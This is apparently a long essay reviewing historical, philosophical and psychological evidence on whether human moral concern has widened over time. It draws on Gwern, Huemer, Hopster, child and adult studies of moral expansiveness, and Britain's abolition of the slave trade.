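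Religious believers look like such a case. Gwern notes that Icelanders have delayed construction because of elves, but that the construction then goes ahead. In most countries atheists are a small minority, yet few believers let a spirit's wishes stop a profitable project. Either they still believe in the spirits and care less about them, or they no longer believe in them the way they believe in ordinary things like traffic. Behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, but Gwern leans towards the second, which would put the change back into P.

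The reply is weaker on the wishes of the dead. William of Wykeham, a rich bishop, founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, largely so that its members would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. The college now has one chaplain, no clerks and two prayers a year for Wykeham, according to a passage by Richard Dawkins that Gwern quotes. Dawkins, a fellow of the college, admitted feeling a twinge of guilt.

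Nobody doubts that Wykeham existed, wanted the prayers and paid for them. A fellow who does not believe in purgatory can hold, as a factual belief, that the prayers would do Wykeham no good, but could still think the college owes him what it accepted his money to do. Two people can agree about everything that happens to a body and mind at death and still disagree about whether one can wrong someone who will never know.

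English law also restricts how long a will can tie up property. Gwern sees this as disregard for the dead, but legislators and judges may have been protecting the living, which is compatible with respecting the dead. The economist Timur Kuran argues that Islamic waqfs, charities whose founders fixed their purposes permanently, absorbed a growing share of the economy and held back growth. The dead are still Gwern's best example, because a change in factual beliefs explains only part of the shift.

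Infants are the group that most clearly gained protection in the period Gwern covers. The Twelve Tables, Rome's early law code, ordered fathers to kill deformed newborns. When Rome later banned infanticide, the Christian writer Tertullian claimed that no law was safer to break. In 2007, 221 infants were murdered in the United States out of 4.3 million births. Pinker estimates that this rate is two to three thousand times lower than the historical average.

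The status of the fetus has moved back and forth instead. Early Christians seem to have allowed some abortions that most churches now condemn, while many states now permit abortions that they used to punish. Pinker notes that about the same share of pregnancies ends in abortion today as once ended in infanticide, and that anyone who counts abortion as violence against children must conclude that the West has made no progress in this area. Lewis's distinction doesn't help much, because opponents in this dispute often agree about how developed a fetus is at ten weeks and disagree about what that implies.

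In *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, a summary of the essay with readers' replies, one reader makes a version of this argument by comparing abortion to slavery, as a case in which a powerful group denies that its victims are fully persons. The summary's author answers that a woman who does not want to bring a child into the world has a much weightier claim than a person who wants to eat meat. A historian cannot count abortion as a gain or a loss without first deciding what a fetus is owed, which is the question in dispute.

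### Widening by what measure?

Another reader of the same summary argues that, in modern societies, beings rarely drop out of the moral circle unless people stop believing that they exist or can feel. But the amount of concern they get constantly rises and falls, because people have limited time to divide among groups.

Gwern claims in the subtitle that modern ethics excludes as many beings as it includes, but the essay contains no count to support this. The losses might roughly balance the gains if we count kinds of being, but if we count individuals, billions of living people would outnumber the gods of any pantheon. The total amount of concern can't be calculated because there are no records of it. Gwern does establish that "overall" means nothing until somebody chooses a measure. Premise 2 survives in a narrower form: concern for living people outside one's own group has grown in recent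 centuries, at least in law and professed belief, while concern for some other beings has shrunk.

A comment on *The Moral Circle is not a Circle* offers a way to avoid this. The commenter argues that people valued gods, ancestors and sacred cows for reasons unrelated to sentience, so losing concern for them is not evidence about whether the circle of sentient beings has widened. This is a reasonable way to narrow the question. But people who worshipped those gods would have objected to it, because it selects the evidence using a criterion that the winning side adopted later.

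### The hindsight problem

This objection applies to the whole record, because people today judge the expansion by values that it helped to produce.

Even aimless change would look like a success by that standard. Suppose a society's view on some question moves one step in a random direction every century. The typical distance between its view today and its view n centuries ago is then √n steps:

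| Centuries ago | Typical distance from today's view |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step |
| 4 | 2 steps |
| 9 | 3 steps |
| 16 | 4 steps |

People who grade the moral views of past ages by their similarity to today's will find the distant past worst and each later age a little better on average. They would find the same pattern wherever moral views had happened to drift.

Beren Millidge raised this problem in a comment on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He wrote that today's morality would probably look bad to an ancient Egyptian, since modern people are "really bad at worshipping Ra" (the sun god) and neglect their *ba*, part of the soul in Egyptian belief. The Egyptian might agree with us after enough reflection, but Millidge noted that we would say that whether or not it were true. The only general solution he knew of was to freeze both a person's values and the concepts behind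 them, which would have ruled out all moral change, including the abolition of slavery.

Lewis's distinction answers part of this. The Egyptian's complaint about Ra rests on a belief about what Ra is and does, so it might disappear if he came to think that the sun is a ball of gas. He might still complain that modern people let their parents die among strangers, because that complaint doesn't depend on what he believes about the sun.

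Steven Byrnes gives a psychological reason why it is so hard to step outside one's own values. Many words that seem to describe things also praise or condemn them, as in the joke "I am firm, you are obstinate". "Human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". Byrnes argues that when someone considers whether an unfamiliar way of life counts as human flourishing, she imagines it from several angles, notices whether it appeals to her and answers accordingly. The concept seems to extend perfectly to new cases only because her answers come from her own innate drives each time.

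Byrnes calls this a perceptual illusion. He meant it as a warning to people who hope to give an AI a concept such as flourishing without the drives humans use to apply it. After reading Millidge's comments, he wrote that he might have been thinking about the illusion "kinda wrong", but he did not offer an alternative. The difficulty remains for judgements about history, because someone who decides whether human compassion generalized well by imagining a freed slave and feeling glad is relying on the same compassion they are trying to judge.

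It might help to look at how people's values changed instead of where they ended up. Values that spread through evidence and open discussion seem more trustworthy than values that spread through propaganda. But in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that it is very hard to draw a principled line between good ways of changing people's goals, such as counsel, and bad ways, such as manipulation. For example, an abolitionist pamphlet with an emotionally powerful picture on its cover could count as either.

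### Huemer's case that liberal values are true

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues that the historical pattern supports moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them and that people can know some of these truths. By "liberalism" he means a broad outlook that treats persons as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion.

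Huemer's evidence covers nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonization. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Aristotle approved of hunting people to enslave them, but no country now allows slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Huemer also argues that the British Empire gave way to Gandhi's protests because the British had a conscience, whereas Genghis Khan would have had him killed.

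Random drift could explain why people approve of where they have ended up, but it could not easily explain why the changes fit one coherent outlook, have continued in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every country. Huemer compares these changes to the growth of science. Ancient Egyptians believed the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, but their descendants now accept the same geology as everyone else because people in different places gradually discovered the truth. He thinks liberal values spread for a similar reason.

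In Huemer's account, reason gives people some ability to see moral truths, but emotion, custom and self-interest distort their view. In each generation, a few people who are slightly less biased than their neighbours notice an error or two and argue against it. John Locke, for example, defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists. Once readers had accepted his position, the next reformers could argue for tolerating atheists too. Huemer argues that reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and more often work in influential professions.

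Huemer argues that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, then people were likely to recognize its injustice eventually and abolish it. He does not claim that injustice itself acts on the world like a force. He also argues that liberal beliefs do not seem to come from genes or tribal loyalty, since they require people to stop favouring their own side.

Describing the trend as a move towards liberal values avoids some of the hindsight problem, because an opponent of those values could still confirm that it happened. Huemer rejects using a culture's own morals to prove them right, which he calls "bootstrapping". His case therefore depends on whether moral truth is the best explanation of the trend.

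### Explaining the trend without moral truth

In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) accepts that a trend exists but thinks it is less robust than Huemer suggests, and partly a product of selective examples and a Western point of view. His main argument is that Huemer's trends were never independent. Campaigns against slavery and racism overlapped, the end of empires spread democracy, and movements for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's language of rights.

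If each of Huemer's nine issues had an even chance of moving in a liberal direction, independently of the others, the chance that all nine would do so would be 1 in 512. If one common cause moved them all together, the chance would be 1 in 2. The real figure lies between these, and the more closely the issues are connected, the smaller the coincidence that Huemer wants to explain.

Societies also influenced one another. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations in 1948 after a war that had affected many of them. Hopster adds that countries became alike in wealth, technology and health, that wage labour offered an alternative to slavery, and that similar problems of cooperation tend to produce similar rules. His explanation also covers reversals such as Nazi Germany, whereas Huemer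 can only say that bias grew stronger there, which describes the reversal without explaining it.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, attributes most of the change in values to wealth. National values differ along two main dimensions, one of which closely follows average income, and when a country's income jumps, its values jump too. Huemer had objected that aristocrats were rich and secure but far from liberal. Hanson answers that national wealth and personal wealth often have different effects. For example, richer countries spend a larger share of income on medicine, while richer people within a country spend a smaller share. But in the 60-country survey by Cappelen and colleagues, income correlated slightly negatively with universalism, so wealth may explain support for democracy better than it explains concern for strangers.

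Hanson also doubts that the trend looks like learning. A rational person who can foresee how her opinion will change should change it now, so her opinions shouldn't drift steadily in one direction. Gwern also finds it odd that reformers can predict moral progress that nobody has yet made. Huemer can fairly answer that his learners are far from ideally rational and that custom lets them change their views only a little at a time. It is harder for him to answer Hanson's remark that the record shows change but doesn't clearly show convergence, because nobody has measured whether the world's moral views were more varied three thousand years ago.

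Contact and common causes predict a shared direction about as well as moral truth does, and they explain the reversals better, so the trend is only weak evidence that liberal values are true. It isn't evidence that they are false. One can also believe in moral progress without accepting Huemer's realism, as Sauer does in *Moral Teleology*.

Neither side of this dispute fully supports the argument from moral expansion. If Huemer is right, the expansion was a success, but reason achieved it by overcoming evolved feelings, so premise 3 fails. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas gives the drives a larger role. He thinks liberal values spread through self-interest and because prosperous, orderly societies make empathy easier. But he also argues that beliefs based on empathy do not track moral truth, so his explanation supports premise 3 but removes the reason to call the result good. Huemer's evidence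 is also almost entirely about human beings, and has little bearing on hens or people not yet born.

### What a fair test would require

To test whether care generalizes well, a historian would have to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. The historian would list every kind of being that people in the period thought might matter, including gods, the dead and the unborn, and record losses as carefully as gains. The sample would need to include societies that had little contact with one another, since fifty countries that signed the same declaration are not fifty independent observations. For each case, the historian would need separate evidence of what people believed about the being and how much they cared about it.

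Someone who credits the drives could then make a prediction without any moral judgement. If compassion responds to helplessness and visible distress, people should become concerned for newly familiar beings that show these cues sooner than for equally familiar beings that do not, and this should hold in Egypt as much as in England. If the prediction succeeded, it would show that the drives extend to new cases in a regular way, which would meet the standard of cues, but not that the results are morally good.

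The best available judges for the moral standard are people who have lived on both sides of a boundary. Hopster points out that excluded groups often drove historical moral change by demanding their due, and that values changed when those groups joined the discussion. A former slave's preference for freedom does not depend on what modern readers think of slavery. Giving that preference weight is still a moral choice, but many people in earlier societies could have accepted it, since most of them thought their own wishes mattered.

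Hens and people not yet born cannot testify in this way. For them, a tester would first have to state a moral standard, for example that care should depend on the capacity to suffer, and then report how well the drives met it. Someone who rejected the standard could accept the measurements and still deny that they showed success.

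## Where concern starts and where it fades: children, animals and future people

Psychologists, unlike historians, can choose their cases and put the same question to a five-year-old and an adult. The competing accounts of moral expansion predict different answers. If reasoning widened concern, young children should care mostly about people close to them and extend their concern further as they learn to think impartially. If culture sets the boundary, children in different countries should start out much alike and diverge as they pick up local norms. If wide concern comes from social drives, it should appear early and vary with cues such as faces and cries.

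### What young children think people owe to strangers

The first prediction has a long history in developmental psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg, who divided moral development into stages, thought children gradually discover through reasoning that every human being has value, regardless of local conventions. Some evidence fits his view. Older children give more stickers to strangers than younger children do, and are more willing to give up something of their own to correct an inequality that affects other people.

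*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews newer experiments suggesting that moral concern instead narrows as children grow up. It defines moral concern as a sense of obligation to help or protect others, and focuses on what children between about five and ten say about these obligations.

Marshall and her colleagues told stories to children in Germany, the United States, India, Japan and Uganda. In each story, a child had fallen or was hungry, and a parent, a friend or a stranger was nearby. Younger children in all five countries generally said that the bystander had to help, whoever it was. Older German and American children thought that only parents had to. Older children in India and Japan mostly still held friends and strangers responsible too, and older children in Uganda did so even more than younger ones.

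This result fits the cultural account well, because the children's views began much the same and diverged as they grew up. It is harder to reconcile with the view that strangers first enter the circle through reasoning. Ten-year-olds reason better than five-year-olds, yet in Germany and America they had a narrower idea of who must help. Singer could answer that he was explaining how societies changed, not how children develop, and that few ten-year-olds have followed an argument about impartiality to its conclusion.

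Marshall and Wilks found something similar for physical distance. They told American adults and children aged five to nine about a person in need and a bystander who could help, either nearby or far away. At both distances, younger children were more likely than older children or adults to say the bystander had to help. The younger children tended to mention how bad the situation was: "She might have broken her leg." Older children more often said that nobody has to help anyone, "because everyone gets to choose what they want to do." Marshall and colleagues suggest that younger children see such situations as more serious and older ones have absorbed their culture's ideas about individual choice.

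The gap between children and adults is much larger for animals. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked American adults and children aged five to nine whom they would save if they could not save everyone. The children tended to choose two dogs over one person, and ten pigs over one person. The adults chose to save one person rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs. If the value of lives adds up, the children valued a dog at more than half a person, and the adults valued it at less than a hundredth. Later studies found the same pattern in Poland and Spain.

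Another experiment compared animals that people usually eat, such as chickens, with animals they don't, such as the kakapo, a flightless parrot. Children were more likely than adults to think it wrong to harm animals for food. The researchers also described some of the animals as intelligent, and adults were more inclined than children to ignore this when they thought of the animal as food. The low standing of chickens therefore seems to be at least partly learned.

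The children's answers are not obviously morally better than the adults'. Someone can think adults care far too little about pigs and still deny that two dogs outweigh a person.

The answers also may not show what children care about. Marshall and colleagues focused on judgements partly because expense or social pressure can stop people from acting on what they believe. Some studies of children's behaviour find that they favour friends and relatives more as they get older, and others find the opposite. Marshall and colleagues consider this evidence too mixed to support a conclusion. In the stories about strangers and distance, nobody has to choose between helping one person and another, and young children may not yet understand that help uses up time and money. Apart from the bystander experiment, most of the research took place in rich Western countries.

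The children's age makes it hard to credit innate drives for their judgements. Most children cannot give and explain such judgements until they are four or five, and by then adults have spent years telling them to be kind to everyone. A child who had learned the rule "help people who are hurt" would say yes to every version of the bystander story. The reasons children give are slight evidence against this learned-rule explanation. American three- to five-year-olds justified helping by saying things like "She needs help", which refers to the other person's interests rather than a rule, but they could have learned to give such reasons too.

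### Favouritism before speech

Infants have had less time to learn, and studies of them give less support to the idea that concern starts out broad. Marshall and colleagues list *Not Noble Savages After All*, a 2018 paper by Karen Wynn, Paul Bloom and others, among works that defend the older view that people start out self-interested and narrow, and need reason to recognise that distant others matter.

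*Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle* (Graham, Waytz and colleagues, 2017) collects evidence on both sides. At five or six months, infants prefer to look at people who have just spoken their own language in a native accent. At ten months they prefer to take a toy from someone who speaks it, and at twelve months they are more likely to choose a food that such a person has endorsed. Three-year-olds handing things out give more to siblings and friends than to strangers.

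Most of the infant findings concern whom babies like to look at or copy, so a baby who prefers a native speaker's toy may still be upset by a foreigner's tears. It is harder to explain away the finding that infants who cannot yet talk prefer characters who help those similar to the infant and harm those who are different. Byrnes's model allows for spite as well as compassion, but this result would mean that being different can be enough to make someone an enemy.

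Even-handedness also appears early. One-year-olds help unrelated strangers finish what they are trying to do, with no clear benefit to themselves. By about 15 months, infants look longer at an unequal division than at an equal one, which researchers take as a sign that the infants expected equality. Three-year-olds may favour their own friends, but when they decide how a doll should hand out toys, they choose equal shares.

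Graham and colleagues infer that, from very early in life, people have two opposed tendencies: to favour those close to them and to show equal concern for all. They think both are probably at least partly innate, though they can't rule out learning. If so, the drives account correctly predicts that some wide concern appears early, but this adds little support for premise 3. We can't predict which tendency will prevail just from both being innate, and the differences among the older children in the five countries suggest that upbringing strongly influences the outcome.

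### Pictures of 52 species

Adults' choices can help show whether concern follows need, increasing with a being's capacity to suffer, or follows cues, increasing with how clearly the being displays features that people recognise.

Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, showed people pairs of pictures of different species. Some participants chose the organism whose feelings they thought they could understand better. The rest imagined that both were in danger of death and chose which to save first. The 52 species ranged from humans and chimpanzees to plants, whose lineage separated from ours about 1.5 billion years ago. The researchers left out domestic animals, because people may have bred them to be appealing, and young animals, because infant features can increase empathy. They analysed the choices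 of 2,347 European adults, each of whom saw 22 pairs.

A species' score was the share of its pairings in which people chose it. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 for empathy and from 0.08 to 0.79 for compassion. Both were lower for species whose last common ancestor with humans lived longer ago, and the two were closely correlated (r = 0.87). The decline levelled off at about 611 million years for empathy and 565 million for compassion, with wide margins of error.

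Participants saw only pictures, so they could respond to relatedness only through the organisms' appearance. Miralles and colleagues propose that closer relatives share more visible features with us, and that these features trigger responses people normally have to one another. The levelling-off of empathy scores at greater evolutionary distances supports this proposal. Plants, fungi, and jellyfish and their relatives all lack a head and a front or back, so the more distantly related among them have no more of these features to lose. Starfish, sea squirts and bivalves such as scallops are more closely related to us, but they have unusual bodies, and their empathy scores were about as low as those of plants and fungi.

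This matches Millidge's prediction that empathy should weaken with evolutionary distance. Batson's experiment seems to conflict with it, because readers felt more for a dog than for a student. But all of Batson's characters had faces, so vulnerability could have made the difference.

If concern ought to follow suffering, the participants' ranking may have been roughly right. A chimpanzee can probably suffer in more ways than a scallop, so ranking organisms by resemblance to humans mostly gives the same order as ranking them by capacity to suffer. The exceptions are more informative. The oak received far more compassion than other plants, although it presumably feels nothing, and the tick received far less than its relatives.

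Neither a capacity to suffer nor a face can explain why people like oaks. Miralles and colleagues suggest that people may like them for their size, long life or upright, vaguely human shape, and that people dislike ticks because parasites are a threat. But great white sharks received a fairly high compassion score even though they can also be a threat.

People's knowledge and beliefs also affect their concern. Participants' diets affected their choices about whom to save more than their judgements about whose feelings they understood, and evolutionary distance had a weaker effect on those choices than on the judgements. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, adds that people often feel more compassion for octopuses after learning about their intelligence and for bees after learning about their cooperation. Cues seem to set a starting level of concern, which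 knowledge and principle can then raise or lower. Miralles and colleagues caution that studies of people such as hunter-gatherers and herders are needed to show that the same trend holds outside Europe.

### How much each being counts

*Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2016) introduced a scale that measures how much a target matters to people, whereas choosing between two pictures only shows which one matters more. The Moral Expansiveness Scale lists 30 targets, three in each of ten categories. People place each target in an inner circle if they feel personally responsible for its welfare (3 points), in an outer circle if they feel moderate concern (2), at the fringes if they feel little (1), or outside the boundary (0). Each category can therefore score from 0 to 9, and a person's total from 0 to 90.

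In the first study, 117 American adults gave these average scores:

| Category | Average score (0–9) |
|---|---|
| Family and friends | 8.90 |
| In-group | 6.40 |
| Revered people | 5.39 |
| Stigmatized people | 5.35 |
| Out-group | 4.52 |
| High-sentience animals | 3.85 |
| Environment | 3.53 |
| Low-sentience animals | 2.64 |
| Plants | 2.52 |
| Villains | 1.10 |

Closeness and good character explain the human part of this ranking much better than need does. A villain can suffer as much as anyone's brother, yet villains scored less than half as high as plants. Need also cannot explain why natural environments scored higher than low-sentience animals, since a landscape has no feelings. Byrnes's model predicts the effect of closeness and character, but it explains less about why people care about landscapes.

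People's scores for concern about out-groups were barely related to their scores for concern about the environment (r = 0.15), with each accounting for only about 2% of the variation in the other. This conflicts with the image of a circle, which suggests that anyone whose concern extends as far as nature must already care about foreigners and other outsiders. People who cared about high-sentience animals did usually care about low-sentience ones too (r = 0.81). But concern for out-groups and concern for the environment seem to be largely separate, which is hard to explain with a single drive.

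Totals in this first sample ranged from 17 to 84, with an average of 44. A second sample of 119 Americans averaged 54, so the figures depend a good deal on who answers. In the second sample, people with higher totals also said they were more willing to donate a kidney to various people, from a charity worker to a convicted murderer, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.25).

Gwern might notice that the categories leave out gods and ancestors. Crimston and colleagues originally included objects such as rocks, but dropped them because most participants struggled to think about an object's moral standing. People who worshipped sacred stones might have found this easier. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether concern has grown or shrunk overall, and a modern list of categories would miss losses of the kind Gwern describes.

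### The heatmap that people misread

The best-known picture of the moral circle is a pair of heatmaps, one for American liberals and one for conservatives, from *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019). The researchers gave 131 Americans a diagram of 16 rings, which ran from immediate family at the centre to "all things in existence" at the edge. Participants divided 100 "moral units" among the rings and, in a separate task, clicked on a ring to show how far their moral circle extended.

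The heatmaps show where people clicked in the second task. Conservatives tended to click nearer the centre and liberals further out. *moral circles* (2024), a reanalysis of the data, quotes the instructions, which told participants that the number they chose "includes the numbers below it as well". Someone who clicked on "all mammals" was therefore also including family, friends and all other human beings.

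Many people have misread the bright patches as showing where each group's concern is concentrated. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, records that conservatives have used the picture since 2024 to argue that liberals care less about their families than about strangers and migrants. The original caption makes this mistake easier because it says the heatmaps show the "highest moral allocation", a phrase that fits the units task better. The colour scales also differ, with a maximum of 20 for liberals and 12 for conservatives.

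The researchers built a trade-off into the units task by giving participants only 100 units, so every unit they gave to whales was one fewer for their cousins. More liberal participants divided their units more equally between human and nonhuman categories.

Waytz and colleagues then let 263 other people hand out as many units as they liked. Liberals still gave a slightly larger proportion to nonhumans, but political views were no longer linked to the total people gave to humans. This second result is weak evidence because participants' totals ranged from 10 to 10<sup>53</sup>, and a few enormous answers can outweigh all the others.

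*Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026) provides better evidence. The psychologist Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues tested the popular reading directly, using the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which lets people rate their family and strangers independently. One sample of 1,000 people was representative of the United States, and another pooled 3,201 participants from four online surveys.

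Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*, reports that liberals and conservatives alike put the people closest to them first. In the representative sample, people who expressed more concern for human outsiders also tended to express more for their relatives. Political views often explained only 1 to 3% of the variation in concern for distant targets. Caring about outsiders therefore need not reduce concern for those closest, at least in questionnaires, where expressing concern requires no sacrifice.

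### People who do not exist yet

If the drives responded only to cues that are present, hardly anyone would care about people who will live in 2300. Byrnes's hypothesis allows for more concern, and on Singer's account people would care about the future to the extent that they accept the argument for impartiality.

Law and colleagues included future generations in a third study, of 899 adults. According to Dolan, participants of every political outlook still rated their close relationships highest. When given 100 points to divide, liberals gave more points to future generations and plants than conservatives did, and slightly fewer to their family and friends.

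Some participants allocate part of a fixed budget to people not yet born. This counts against the simplest cue-based account, but it is hard to say which of the other accounts it supports. The phrase "future generations" may make participants think of their own grandchildren, whose faces they expect to see. They may also approve of the phrase on principle without feeling anything for the people it describes. The difference between liberals and conservatives suggests that norms play some part, since both groups presumably have much the same drives.

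The number of future people also makes such scores hard to interpret. Suppose a woman gives 40 points to ten relatives and friends, and ten points to the ten billion people who might be born over the next century. Each relative or friend gets four points, and each future person gets a billionth of a point. An impartial reasoner would object to that ratio, but the woman may never have thought about it, because she was rating a category rather than the individuals in it.

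Feelings are unlikely to correct the imbalance. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, cite evidence that empathy tends not to grow in proportion to the number of people affected, which is called scope insensitivity, and that people respond more strongly to one victim with a name, a photograph or a story. Both tendencies put future people at a disadvantage, because there are very many of them and nobody can identify any of them.

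Future people are also easy to ignore because nobody sees them. *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* still recommends trying to direct empathy better, arguing that people without it might have little motivation to help anyone.

Some evidence suggests that empathy can be redirected. Law and colleagues cite studies in which stories, imagination and perspective-taking extended empathy to distant or faceless people, at least temporarily. A novel could build concern for the people of 2300, as the film *Free Willy* did for whales.

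### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Averages are a poor guide to how far social drives can take particular people. Psychologists call people "extraordinary altruists" if they make large sacrifices for strangers, such as giving a kidney to someone they have never met. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law and colleagues compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger with 119 effective altruists, members of the movement Singer described that tries to do the most good it can. They also tested 176 ordinary adults with similar backgrounds.

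Concern for strangers may come from strong feelings in some people and from reasoning in others. Organ donors reported more empathic concern than ordinary adults, less difficulty identifying their own emotions, and fewer psychopathic traits. Earlier studies had also found that their brains responded more strongly to other people's suffering. Effective altruists did not significantly exceed ordinary adults on any measure of empathy, and they were worse at recognising emotions in written statements. But they enjoyed effortful thinking more and did better on difficult reasoning problems.

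Both groups were unusually generous. Effective altruists said they gave away 15.5% of their income, and organ donors 10.5%. When participants chose between a smaller sum for themselves and a larger one for people at various social distances, both groups gave up more than ordinary adults did, and the organ donors gave up the most. These sums were hypothetical. Only one task involved real money, and in that task a single randomly chosen decision determined where a $1 donation went.

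Among the ordinary adults, empathy seemed to predict impartial and effective helping better than reasoning did. But the main measure of empathy combined the compassion Bloom approves of with awareness of one's own emotions and a lack of psychopathic traits, so the result is weaker evidence against him than it looks.

A companion paper, *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025), used the Moral Expansiveness Scale to compare how far concern extended in the same three groups. Organ donors felt as much concern for friends and family as ordinary adults. They felt more for every other category of people, including villains, and for high-sentience animals. Effective altruists extended extra concern to low-sentience animals as well, but felt less for their friends and family than either other group. Neither kind of altruist differed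 from ordinary adults in concern for plants or the environment.

The people with the strongest feelings widened their concern mainly to other humans and the animals most like humans, while those who relied more on argument also extended it to less familiar animals. We would expect this pattern if drives need help from reasoning where cues are weak. But effective altruists belong to a movement with its own norms, so culture could explain their concern for less familiar animals just as well. With only 65 organ donors, the study could also have missed a small increase in donors' concern for these animals.

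Effective altruists were also much more willing to accept harm to a few people for the sake of many. They scored about one standard deviation above ordinary adults, and the gap with the organ donors was slightly larger. The organ donors valued loyalty to their own group more than effective altruists or ordinary adults did, which suggests that people can have strong local ties and still make sacrifices for strangers.

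Law and colleagues measured people's traits after they had donated an organ or joined a movement, so the comparisons can't show that empathy or reasoning made them generous. Donating a kidney might itself change how someone feels about strangers. Organ donors are also very rare, so they show how far drive-based care can extend in some people, while the ordinary adults better show how far it usually extends.

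## A historical test: the abolition of the British slave trade

Surveys can measure how far people's concern extends today, but not what made a whole society extend it. Britain's abolition of its slave trade is a good case for comparing the explanations because campaigners, planters and politicians all left detailed records. Britain gave up a profitable business for the sake of people who lived thousands of miles away and had no vote.

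### From the first petitions to the naval patrols

The campaign began among the Quakers, a small Protestant group. Many of them had owned or traded slaves until their society resolved around 1760 to stop. Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, and four years later a committee in London began to coordinate a national campaign. Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, spent most of his working life on the campaign, and William Wilberforce led it in Parliament. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, count 519 petitions in 1791 and 1792, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the number of adult men in Britain.

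The House of Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the House of Lords blocked it. War with revolutionary France then made reform look dangerous, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807.

Campaigners had expected slavery to decline once planters could no longer buy new captives. When it didn't, they set out in 1823 to free the roughly 800,000 people enslaved in British colonies. Parliament agreed in 1833, after receiving 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures. It paid the slaveholders £20 million and made most of the freed people keep working without pay as "apprentices" until another round of petitions ended that arrangement in 1838.

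From 1819 the Royal Navy also kept a squadron off West Africa to catch slave ships. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), British patrols captured about 1,600 ships, freed about 150,000 people, and used over 14% of the fleet at their peak around 1850. Slavers still carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850, so the patrols freed fewer than one person for every ten shipped. The trade ended only when the importing countries stopped buying. Brazil banned imports in 1850, after British warships burned slave ships in its harbours, and Cuba banned them in 1867.

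### What each explanation predicts

If sympathy ended the trade, opposition should have started among people who saw the suffering, or soon after pictures and stories made it vivid to others. If reasoning ended it, opposition should have started after someone made a new argument or exposed a contradiction, and opponents should have objected to all slavery, not just the enslavement of their own people.

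The cultural and institutional account predicts that opposition to the slave trade grew when opposing it started to bring people status or advantage, and that laws against the trade passed when the political balance allowed. If moral boundaries shift without expanding, people should have become less concerned about some other groups as they became more concerned about Africans.

### Pictures, survivors and novels

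Abolitionists worked hard to arouse sympathy. In the late 1780s they circulated a plan of the slave ship *Brookes*, with 454 people packed into its hold. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, reproduces the plan with Clarkson's recollection that it seemed to horrify everyone who saw it. Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano, who had both survived slavery, published books against the trade in 1787 and 1789. Sinha, in *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism*, considers such writings crucial to the movement and criticises earlier historians for neglecting them. On Byrnes's model, compassion requires thinking of others as people who suffer, and the plan or a survivor's account could make readers think of Africans that way.

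In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt suggests that readers were ready to respond because novels had taught them to imagine the inner lives of people unlike themselves. She points to novels written as letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie* (1761). Pamela is a servant, and readers far above her in rank worried about what would happen to her. Hunt thinks the habit of imagining other people's lives helped make equal human rights seem self-evident.

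The dates fit, since the novels came out a generation before the petitions. But the French also wept over *Julie*, and France restored slavery in 1802 after abolishing it during the Revolution. Brown told 80,000 Hours that antislavery helped create the new culture of feeling as much as it resulted from it. He gave the example of the Royal Navy, where captains could have sailors whipped 70 or 80 times, and said that revulsion at whipping on plantations helped turn people against whipping at sea. However, he now gives more weight than he once did to the value eighteenth-century people began to place on intense emotion.

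People could feel horror and do nothing, which is a bigger problem for the sympathy account. Brown found many people who learned about the slave trade, called it evil and went on with their lives. He compares them to New Yorkers, himself included, who walk past homeless people in winter and think that somebody should do something.

### Why daily contact did so little

Planters, overseers and ship's officers had seen enslaved people suffer every day for centuries. If seeing distress were enough to turn people against slavery, they should have been the first abolitionists. Brown knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because its slaveholders no longer wanted it.

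The Quakers provide a small natural experiment, because two groups with the same faith both lived alongside enslaved people but differed in how much they stood to lose if slavery ended. In the late seventeenth century, many Quakers lived in Barbados, where the whole economy depended on enslaved labour. A few objected to slaveholding, but others quickly silenced them, and no significant Quaker movement against slavery ever developed there. In Pennsylvania and its neighbours, enslaved people usually made up 5 to 10% of the population and did the same work as poor whites. Quakers there eventually questioned slavery, which they could do without threatening their whole society.

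There were exceptions, such as Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who saw slavery in Barbados and spent the rest of his life trying to turn other Quakers against it. But even people who had been enslaved did not always oppose slavery. Brown describes West African princes who traded slaves until other traders captured them and shipped them to the Americas. When they got home, they went back to slave trading, apparently because they thought slavery was wrong only for people of their rank.

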